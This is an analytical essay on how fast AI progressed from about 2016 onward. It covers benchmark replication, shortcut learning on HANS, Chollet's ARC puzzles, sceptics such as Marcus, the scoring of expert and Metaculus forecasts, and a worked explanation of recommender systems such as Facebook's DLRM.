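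Such findings became more sweeping as people repeated them. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* reported that one study of neural networks had found "no clear evidence of performance improvements over a 10-year period". This was the pruning study, in which the evidence was too messy to show whether performance had improved. Hutson had also looked for fields with this problem, so his article cannot show how common it was across AI.

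Most of these studies examined small changes to a method, such as a new loss function or a new rule for removing weights. The large gains in the benchmark table came mainly from better network designs, more data and more computation, and the replication studies tend to support those gains. Changing the network added ten points on the bird photographs, while thirteen years of new loss functions added nothing. A field can improve quickly even when much of its published research is worthless. Gwern, who thought progress was fast, also complained in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that elaborate systems raised a score slightly, sometimes only through artefacts, and then disappeared.

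### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A fair comparison can still overrate a program that has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training and test examples but fails elsewhere. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" for this in 2020. One of the clearest demonstrations came from a task in which a program must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

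McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that programs meant to judge whether one sentence implies another were often just checking whether the second reused words from the first. In MNLI, the usual training set for this task, that rule is right in 2,158 of the cases where it applies and wrong in 261. It fails badly when word order matters. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse", although the words are the same.

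McCoy and colleagues wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs, in which this rule and two related ones were wrong exactly half the time. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the rules gave the correct answer, but scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when they gave the wrong one. It got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong. People also found HANS harder, but online workers scored 76% and language experts 97%, and the workers did about equally well whether the rules were right or wrong.

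The training data was largely at fault. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and BERT then did very well on HANS. Its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so anyone watching only that score would have missed the improvement. But when the researchers left one kind of sentence out of the extra training, BERT sometimes failed completely on that kind.

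In a follow-up, McCoy and two colleagues trained BERT a hundred times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. The MNLI scores all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. These results are strong evidence that models with similar scores on a language benchmark could differ greatly in ability, and they justify more skepticism about higher scores than the ImageNet study does.

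Some later models relied less on shortcuts. In 2020 Lifu Tu and colleagues found that RoBERTa, which shares BERT's design but was trained on much more text, answered roughly three-quarters of HANS correctly without special training. Its broader training seems to have helped it learn from the few counterexamples in MNLI.

Image recognition improved in the same way. CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, was trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. It matched an older network's 76.2% on ImageNet without using the ImageNet training set. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60% and the older network 25%, so programs with the same benchmark score could perform very differently outside the test. Yet CLIP also classified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

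### The complaint that programs lacked generality

A program can be honestly good at a task and still be good at nothing else. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a theory around this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying huge amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula is:

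intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalising is harder when the task differs more from what the system has practised. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 with a small selection of the game's characters. Ordinary players still found ways to beat it within days of its public release. The example is slightly unfair, because OpenAI Five won over 99% of its public games. But a few teams found a weakness and won repeatedly, and the program could not adapt to them during play.

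Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows about three examples of a grid before and after a change, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The change is different in every puzzle, so practice on earlier ones should help only a little. The solver needs only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

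Nearly a thousand teams entered a public contest on ARC in 2020. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, without a neural network. GPT-3 solved none when testers gave it the puzzles as text. These results support Chollet's view that skill at familiar tasks did not bring the ability to learn new ones. But ARC also had faults. The 2020 entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, so brute-force search could solve about half the test without much intelligence in Chollet's sense.

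Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, was more worried about money. VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (July 2019) reported his warning that the computation behind the most advanced systems was growing tenfold a year and could not keep doing so. He told *Wired* that December that an experiment might already cost seven figures but would never cost nine or ten, and that the field would at some point "hit the wall". He also thought deep learning lacked common sense and relied more on matching patterns than on understanding.

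Pesenti thought the gains were real, and told both publications that larger systems worked better. He correctly expected the growth in computation to slow, since a doubling every eight months is a little under threefold a year. But he was wrong about the limit, as Stanford estimates that the cost of training reached nine figures with Gemini Ultra in 2023. By December 2022, in Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*, he was enthusiastic about large language models, though still doubtful about the term "artificial general intelligence".

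Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, made the best-known case against deep learning in the Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022). He thought deep learning suited tasks where a rough answer would do, such as finding a rabbit photo on a phone, but was dangerous where one mistake could kill someone. He argued that it failed on anything far from its training examples. When GPT-3 was given a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

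According to Marcus, more computation would not fix this. The scaling laws described how well models predicted words, which he considered different from understanding them. He also denied that they were laws, since a regularity can stop. Experiments with models larger than GPT-3 had already found weaker improvement in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that creates a new map each time, a program made of explicit rules beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one.

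Marcus wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation, the step-by-step application of explicit rules that ordinary software depends on. He counted AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as early successes of this kind. His essay is a poor source for the view that AI as a whole had gained little, because he accepted two of the period's most impressive results and disputed which part of the design deserved the credit. The individual failures he cites are also weaker evidence than a test such as HANS, because they show that GPT-3 could make absurd mistakes but not how often it did.

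### The reply from GPT-3

Few-shot learning was a good example for people who thought AI was becoming more general. Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to each task by training it on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could type a few worked examples into the prompt and the model would continue the pattern, with no change to its weights. This looks like the right kind of progress under Chollet's definition, because the model seemed to pick up a task from very little practice.

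OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that the model scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE when given 32 examples per task. A BERT model trained on about 125,000 examples scored 69.0, and the best specialised system scored 89.0. GPT-3 also answered 71% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, more than specialised models that also could not look anything up. Examples helped larger models more, which suggested that larger models were better at using them.

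*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* recalls that many early readers found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, because a hundredfold increase in size had produced moderate gains on tests. Opinion changed over the next six months as people tried the model. Both reactions were reasonable, since GPT-3 scored well below specialized models on most tests but nobody had needed to build a separate model for each task.

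Chollet's definition also suggests an objection. GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it might have met a "new" task many times before, and the examples might only have shown it which task to do. OpenAI checked this for three-digit addition, where GPT-3 got about 80% of the problems right. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems, so GPT-3 had not memorised the answers. But its accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and 9% with five, whereas a person who has learned to add can manage another digit. GPT-3 had learned something more general than a list of answers, but much less general than how to do arithmetic. It also did no better than guessing when it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

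Tests could also understate ability. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave models worked examples that included the intermediate steps. With these examples, a later version of GPT-3 solved 47% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 16%, without further training. Gwern had written more generally that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Marcus published his examples of poor reasoning while researchers were still learning how to prompt the models to reason.

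### What later models did on the same puzzles

ARC is a good test of the sceptics' view because Chollet designed it to resist the method they doubted. ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded, now runs the test and verifies scores on hidden puzzles. It released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the original is now called ARC-AGI-1.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
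| 2020 | Contest winner, no neural network | About 20% | – |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 75.7%; 87.5% with far more computation | About 4% (estimate, at the lower setting) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% |

The hidden puzzles were not the same set in every year, so small differences in score mean little, but the main pattern is clear enough. For four years, language models got much larger and barely improved on ARC. Then o3, a reasoning model, solved most of the puzzles, and within fourteen months scores on the original test were close to the maximum. The cost also fell. ARC Prize estimated that o3 had needed about $4,500 of computation per puzzle for its higher score, while GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better a year later for under $12.

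Chollet could fairly object that some of this skill came from training on similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on about 300 of the 800 public ARC puzzles, and the model's much lower score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 suggests that its ability was narrower than its first score implied. At least two of the ordinary people who tried each new puzzle had solved it within two attempts. But the low early scores make the later rise more impressive, because models went from about 4% to 85% on the harder puzzles in little over a year. Chollet called o3's result on the first test a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but denied that it amounted to human-level general intelligence.

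Sceptics in 2022 often claimed both that the systems of the time were brittle and that the method had stalled. HANS, the iPod label and GPT-3's arithmetic are good evidence that those systems were brittle, and later models don't change that. The second claim was a forecast, and it was wrong if "the method" means deep learning, because the reasoning models are still large neural networks that begin by learning to predict text. A narrower forecast, that predicting ever more text would not by itself produce the ability that ARC tests, did much better. GPT-4o's score of 5% on ARC fits that forecast well, and scores rose sharply only with the reasoning models.

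In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus (2024) went through his earlier essay line by line and marked nearly all of it still true. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", but said that his subject had been the obstacles to general intelligence and that he would soften the title only slightly. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he again described the essay as an argument that scaling would not lead to general intelligence. That claim is easier to defend than the essay's title, but it is a much weaker criticism of the years before 2022, because a technology can improve enormously and remain far short of general intelligence.

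Results since that review have been mixed for his case for hybrids. In July 2024 DeepMind tested a hybrid of neural networks and software that checks formal proofs on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal. A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal, writing their proofs in ordinary English without a proof checker.

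## Whether progress fell short of what people expected

People who find progress underwhelming had expected more, but memories of old expectations are unreliable. It is fairer to compare progress with forecasts that people wrote down in advance, with dates or probabilities. Between 2016 and 2022, several groups collected such forecasts about AI, mostly from researchers and practised forecasters, and many can now be checked. Promoters made bolder forecasts, for example about driverless cars and automated radiology, but they had a commercial interest in doing so.

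### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance is not simply wrong if it fails to happen. The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from the outcomes:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, researchers in 2016 gave AI about a 90% chance of winning at professional poker within five and a half years, but only about a 10% chance of writing good code in the programming language Python. Both happened:

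- Poker: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Python: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

The average score is 0.41, which is bad, and nearly all of it comes from the second forecast. A forecaster who was certain and right every time would score 0, one who always said 50% would score 0.25, and one who picked probabilities at random would score about 0.33.

Because the score squares each error, it doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little. Comparing the sum of their probabilities with the number of events that happened does show this. For example, if forecasters give ten events a 30% chance each, they expect three to happen. If six happen, progress was faster than expected.

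### What researchers expected in 2016

The fullest record of expectations at the start of the period is the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI. Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey with three colleagues in May and June 2016, a year before the transformer, and 352 machine learning researchers responded. They estimated how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a hit song, to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

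Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the median forecasts with what laboratories had shown in public by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Since the definition gave a laboratory a year to do the work, he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks by then, and judged that 10 had happened. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21.

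On this evidence, AI as a whole progressed about as fast as researchers had expected. More cautious or more optimistic forecasts would have scored worse. The score worsened to 0.27 when Levermore lengthened every predicted time by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 when he shortened every one by the same factor.

The score is weaker evidence that researchers knew which tasks AI would achieve first. Someone who knew only that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, and gave each task a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, but he tried only one shuffle.

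To calculate the score, he rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability in the survey, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after seven counted as 10%. In his table, 24 tasks counted as 10%, and AI learned to do six of them: make a video from a photograph, transcribe speech, write Python, answer open-ended questions, answer questions with no settled answer, and explain its moves in a game. Those six account for about 70% of the total penalty, and five of them involve language or code.

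Researchers gave each of eight tasks at least even odds, and Levermore judged that AI had not achieved four of them: beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning Atari games from twenty minutes of play, and folding laundry as well as a person. Progress was faster than expected in text and code but slower in games and robotics, so the errors cancelled out and the total came close to the forecast.

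Some of the shortfall in games may reflect a lack of interest. In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and researchers gave AI an even chance of winning by 2020. Levermore thought AI had not won mostly because no laboratory had seriously tried. University teams with modest computing budgets won most of the annual contests. But the organisers suspected that the game was hard for deep learning, so large companies might not have won easily if they had tried.

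### How much the count depends on the judge

Levermore gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 tasks met, because many of the task descriptions were open to interpretation. Readers disputed several of his rulings in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, the forum version of his analysis, and he changed two.

Levermore at first counted the StarCraft task as met. AlphaStar outranked almost every player, but the task was to beat the best players at least half the time, working from a video of the screen. Levermore changed his ruling after a reader pointed out that AlphaStar had not reliably beaten the very best. Another reader replied that DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and that a version without the limit might beat anyone. This is a serious objection because the survey had asked about feasibility.

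The disagreement was sharper over the Atari task, which was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its Agent57 had beaten a standard human score on all 57 games that researchers usually test. Grace (2020), who had helped to run the survey, wrote in *Atari early* that the task was now more likely feasible than not, although the median researcher had given it only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted the task as achieved, but Levermore did not.

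For the school essay, Levermore wanted a complete ChatGPT essay that had earned high marks. He found a teacher who had given two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or less. After a reader pointed to essays by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, he agreed that they were good enough, but still counted the task as unmet because Bing arrived slightly too late. Counting it as met would have raised the total to 11 and worsened the Brier score to 0.24.

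If all three tasks had counted, the total would have been 13, well above the 9 expected, and the Brier score would have been about 0.26, slightly worse than predicting 50% every time. Counting StarCraft would not have changed the Brier score, because researchers had given it even odds.

Other readers thought Levermore had been too generous. The Python task allowed the program only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, but Codex had trained on public code that included sorting programs. Levermore thought the restriction applied to the request, not the training. Readers also questioned his rulings on sorting long lists and on transcribing speech in noisy places. Without these three tasks, the count would fall to 7 and the Brier score would improve to about 0.16. Researchers had given most tasks a low chance, so a stricter judge makes their forecasts look more accurate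 and AI's progress less impressive.

Even the number of tasks researchers expected AI to achieve depends on the survey's wording. Researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median answer of ten years. Those asked for the chance of it happening within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore compared the two wordings for ten forecasts. The second produced a later forecast in five cases, the same one in three and an earlier one in two. He scored only forecasts from the first wording. Using the second would probably have lowered the number of expected tasks and made progress look faster.

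The result also depends on when the forecasts are checked. ChatGPT was less than three months old when Levermore finished, and he counted the task of explaining a game as met partly because ChatGPT could do it. Zhang and colleagues scored the same survey up to January 2022 and found that two milestones had been met, Atari and poker, when 3.9 were expected. They combined the answers differently, so their expected number is not comparable with Levermore's. The shortfall was well within the range of chance, and they noted that nobody had tested recent language models on several of the tasks. Still, someone checking the forecasts at the start of 2022 could reasonably have thought progress was a little slow.

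### How researchers' expectations changed by 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey in late 2019 and gave some respondents a corrected version in March 2020. They analysed forecasts from 296 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. These researchers gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 milestones. They gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, while the 2016 group had said 2059. Their date for AI matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 29 years earlier than the 2016 group's.

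The change is more striking because the 2019 question was stricter. It required someone to achieve the milestone and make it public, while the 2016 question required only that a laboratory could achieve it. If the first three years had disappointed researchers, their forecasts should have moved to later dates.

The shift toward earlier milestone forecasts is uncertain, because most of the 2019 respondents had not taken the previous survey and the shift's statistical significance depended on the test. Among the small group who answered both surveys, milestone forecasts did not move significantly earlier, and one test showed them moving later. Forecasts for machines that could do nearly all human work also barely changed, from 2058 to 2060. So researchers in 2019 seem to have become more optimistic about particular tasks, especially in writing and mathematics, without concluding that AI as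 a whole was ahead of schedule.

The forecasters were still too cautious about Atari. Five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, they predicted an even chance of success by 2024. But by January 2022 only one of their milestones had been reached, compared with 1.65 expected, a difference too small to mean much.

### Forecasters who expected too much

Most forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, covered much shorter periods. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) reviews 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. Half of them ran for 77 days or less. The typical forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did.

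Metaculus users had expected too much, but their Brier score was 0.20, about the same as the researchers' score in the 2016 survey. If the users' probabilities had been right and the questions unrelated, the chance of 11 or fewer successes would have been only about 2.5%. But one delay can affect several AI developments, so Dillon considered this weak evidence that the users were too optimistic.

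Some predictions failed for reasons that had little to do with AI's ability. In one case, nobody seemed to have tried to improve the score. In another, a program met the technical requirements, but its makers had not submitted the work to a journal, which was also a condition of the question. Such accidents matter more when the deadline is short, because a result that arrives three months late counts as a failure.

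Dillon also examined 16 questions that asked for a number. Eight results showed faster or less safe progress than forecast, and eight showed the opposite. But only two fell within the range that Metaculus users thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, when about eight should have. They were much too confident about the size of changes but showed no consistent bias about the direction.

### The contest of August 2021

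In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a forecasting company. The first forecasts were for 30 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: solve school competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
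| MMLU: answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial: recognise altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

MATH requires a full answer, so guessing rarely helps. The best score on it was 6.9% when the contest opened. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The CIFAR-10 test measures robustness, which is a program's ability to withstand small changes that someone deliberately makes to each picture to fool it.

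Forecasters had also given a range for each score that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. The MATH and MMLU results were above those ranges. Video recognition was slightly ahead of the forecast, and robustness was the only one of the four to fall short.

The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text. Google published it on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Steinhardt believed the timing was a coincidence, but it shows that a single date can be an unreliable test of progress.

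The forecasters also had little reason to work hard, because the prize money for each benchmark was $5,000 across four years of forecasts, or about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made some look more certain than they were.

Those problems probably don't explain the whole surprise. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI, which used software without the limit. Samotsvety forecast the best MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast. A day's delay by Google would have made little difference to a forecast that far ahead. The MMLU result didn't depend on lucky timing either, because DeepMind had published Chinchilla in March.

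Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. When he saw the contest forecasts in 2021, he was surprised that people expected MATH scores to exceed 50% by 2025, even though he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Few researchers had published forecasts, so he was guessing, mostly from conversations.

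After the surprise, some forecasts improved quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, and both results fell well within his ranges. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did overall, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. People who studied how Minerva had improved its score could reasonably estimate what would come next, so the earlier errors do not mean progress was unpredictable.

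### Forecasts made at the end of the period

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They made forecasts, discussed their disagreements and could then change their answers. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

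In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers listed the probabilities that each group had given to the AI progress that later occurred:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
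| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the Olympiad forecast alone, the specialists' Brier penalty is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. The largest possible penalty is 1.

These forecasts were about 2024 and 2025, so they show how well people understood the progress made between 2017 and 2022 as it was happening, not how much progress there was. In the first round, superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, probably because many had not yet heard of Minerva. Even after discussion, they were more cautious than the specialists. People who had followed AI fairly carefully up to 2022 still did not expect the advances that came within three years.

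General pessimism about technology cannot explain the errors on AI, because both groups overestimated progress in clean energy. Specialists predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI do not mean they were worse forecasters overall.

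The institute also compared individual forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. On average, the individual forecasts were no more accurate than either rule. But many of the 38 questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, so this does not show that extending the trend would have predicted the AI results.

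The 2022 AI Impacts survey seems to have had a similar problem. A reader of Levermore's analysis noticed that researchers still thought several milestones were about five years away, including some that ChatGPT met within months and at least one that AI had already met. Levermore had looked only briefly at the data, but agreed that many of the forecasts looked bad.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its writer's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months, as AI proved dozens of theorems, the writer decided that the prediction had failed. Closer inspection made this less clear, but the writer's January forecast for software tasks had been too cautious.

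### Whether the choice of tests explains the pattern

Researchers in 2016 were about right overall, Metaculus users in 2021 expected too much progress, and those who forecast language and mathematics scores in 2021 and 2022 expected far too little. Part of the difference arises because the last group predicted scores on particular benchmarks, while the others mostly predicted whether something would happen by a certain date.

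In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger Metaculus tournament that covered several kinds of question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts had no overall bias, but only because errors in different directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock market value of technology companies, though that difference could have been chance.

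One would expect this if AI improved quickly on tests but had less effect elsewhere, though Prieto doubted that the evidence was strong enough to show it. Some of the hardware questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and forecasts on others went wrong when a shortage and demand from cryptocurrency miners raised the price of graphics chips. The number of papers published over six months depends heavily on when conferences set their deadlines. The market value of a technology company is a very indirect measure of what its AI can do.

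The choice of benchmarks probably made progress look more surprising than it was. Scores on new tests tend to start low and can rise suddenly once someone makes a serious attempt. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. When Steinhardt's contest opened, few people had tried to improve the score on MATH, and Minerva's designers then trained it specifically for mathematics. Conversely, a task that no large laboratory works on may stay unsolved for years, as with Angry Birds.

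But low starting scores cannot explain the errors by themselves, because the forecasters knew those scores and could have allowed for a sudden jump, but mostly did not. Choosing benchmarks does not always favour rapid progress, either. The adversarial picture test was also a benchmark, and progress on it was slower than forecast.

The 2016 survey is the best check because its list of tasks predates the transformer and includes laundry, Lego and songs as well as tasks with text. A list that broad should be much less affected by the choice of tests, and overall progress on it was close to what researchers had expected. However, language and code were ahead of the forecasts, while games and robotics were behind. The choice of benchmarks may therefore explain why AI as a whole seemed to be progressing much faster than expected in 2022, but it does not explain the faster progress in language.

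## Recommender systems: how they work and what they were worth

Fast progress in language led to few new products before ChatGPT, but deep learning was already part of daily life for billions of people through recommender systems, which companies used to rank posts, videos, apps and advertisements. Facebook engineers Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* that these systems "still drive much practical success of deep learning within industry today", although academics paid them little attention.

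Deep learning's contribution to that success should be measured by how much it improved on the simpler methods companies had used for years to rank items. Comparing it with an unranked feed would overstate its contribution.

### From a million apps to one screen

A ranking system has to pick a few items from a very large collection in a fraction of a second. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc et al., 2016) describes how Google did this in Google Play, an app store with over a billion users and over a million apps.

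When someone opens the store, the software collects data about the person and the visit, such as country, language, device and hour of the day. A retrieval step then uses simple models and hand-written rules to cut the catalogue to a short list. In Google's speed tests the list held 200 apps, so the slower ranking network had 5,000 times fewer items to score than it would have had with a million apps. Even so, Google's servers scored over 10 million apps a second at peak and had about 10 milliseconds for each visit.

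Facebook's feed worked in much the same way. *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how it narrowed thousands of possible posts to a few dozen. The first step often used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. This is less accurate than a neural network but much faster, so Facebook still used simple methods even though it used deep learning heavily.

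Most of the clues are categories, such as a language, a shop or a particular user, but a neural network can only work with numbers. The system therefore keeps large tables that give each category its own row of numbers, called an embedding. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until they help predict what people do. Google Play used 32 numbers per category. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, needed rows for about 600 million products.

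The ranking network takes the embeddings and predicts how likely the user is to take an action, such as clicking on an advertisement or installing an app. Clicks can be a poor target, because misleading titles attract them too. In 2016 engineers at YouTube described a network that predicted watch time instead. A video that 40% of people would click on and watch for one minute averages 0.4 minutes of watch time per showing. One that 10% would click on and watch for twelve minutes averages 1.2.

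A social network usually predicts several actions and adds them up with weights:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

People choose these weights. From 2017 Facebook counted an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as worth five likes, according to a Washington Post report quoted in beSpacific's *How Facebook's formula fostered rage and misinformation*. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an emoji reaction, and another has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of an emoji reaction. With equal weights the first post ranks higher, by 0.11 to 0.08, but with Facebook's weights the second does, by 0.20 to 0.15. In January 2018 Facebook changed the weights again to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, and The Wall Street Journal (2021) described this as one of the biggest of Facebook's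 many changes to ranking. Changing the weights can transform what people see without any improvement in the AI, which only supplies the probabilities.

For advertisements the score is closer to money. An advertiser offers a price for each click, and the system ranks by expected payment:

expected revenue per thousand views = 1,000 × price per click × chance of a click

An advertisement that pays $0.50 per click and has a 2% chance of being clicked is worth $10 per thousand views. One that pays $2 per click but has a 0.4% chance is worth $8. If a system overestimates the second advertisement's chance enough to show it instead, the company loses $2 per thousand views. This is why small gains in accuracy interested companies so much.

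Finally, the system records what happened. At Google Play, every app on the screen became a training example, labelled 1 if the person installed it and 0 if not, and the ranking network trained on over 500 billion of these examples. Retraining from scratch whenever new data arrived would have taken too long, so Google started each new version with weights from the previous one and checked its quality before releasing it to users. But the records contain no reactions to apps that the old system never showed.

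### A worked example: Facebook's DLRM

Facebook published the code for a typical ranking network in 2019 under the name DLRM, for deep learning recommendation model. It has two small networks with a step between them that compares embeddings:

z = B(x)

p = σ(T(z, and the dot product of every pair among z, w₁, …, wₖ))

Here x is the list of clues that are already numbers, such as the user's age. The bottom network, B, turns x into z, a list the same length as an embedding. The embeddings of the categories are w₁ to wₖ. A dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is high when the lists point the same way. The top network, T, combines its inputs into one score, which σ turns into a probability p.

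Suppose that each list has only two numbers and that the user and the video are the only categories:

- Quantities, after the bottom network: z = (0.5, 0.2)
- User: u = (1.0, −1.0)
- Cooking video: v = (0.8, −0.4)

The dot product of user and video is (1.0 × 0.8) + (−1.0 × −0.4) = 1.2. The other two are z·u = 0.30 and z·v = 0.32. Suppose also that the top network has a single layer with these weights:

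score = −3 + 1.5(u·v) + 0.5(z·u) + 0.5(z·v) + 0.2(z₁ + z₂)

The score is −3 + 1.80 + 0.15 + 0.16 + 0.14 = −0.75, and σ(−0.75) is about 0.32, so the system predicts a 32% chance of a click. For a football video with the embedding (−0.5, 0.5), the same steps give a score of about −4.29 and a 1.4% chance of a click, so the system ranks the cooking video first.

If the user clicks, training adjusts the numbers to raise the prediction. With a step size of 0.1, and changing only the user's row, u becomes about (1.10, −1.03). The predicted chance of a click on the same video rises from 32% to about 36%, as does the chance for similar videos, though by different amounts. This happens without anyone labelling the videos by topic or recording that the user likes cooking.

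Real versions are much larger. Naumov and colleagues tested DLRM on a public set of about 45 million advertising records, each with 13 quantities and 26 categories, which makes 27 lists and 351 dot products. The model had about 540 million weights, more than the larger version of BERT, but most were in the embedding tables, and each prediction used very few of those. DLRM was slightly more accurate than a rival design, but the researchers had tuned neither model extensively, so the comparison shows little about which was better.

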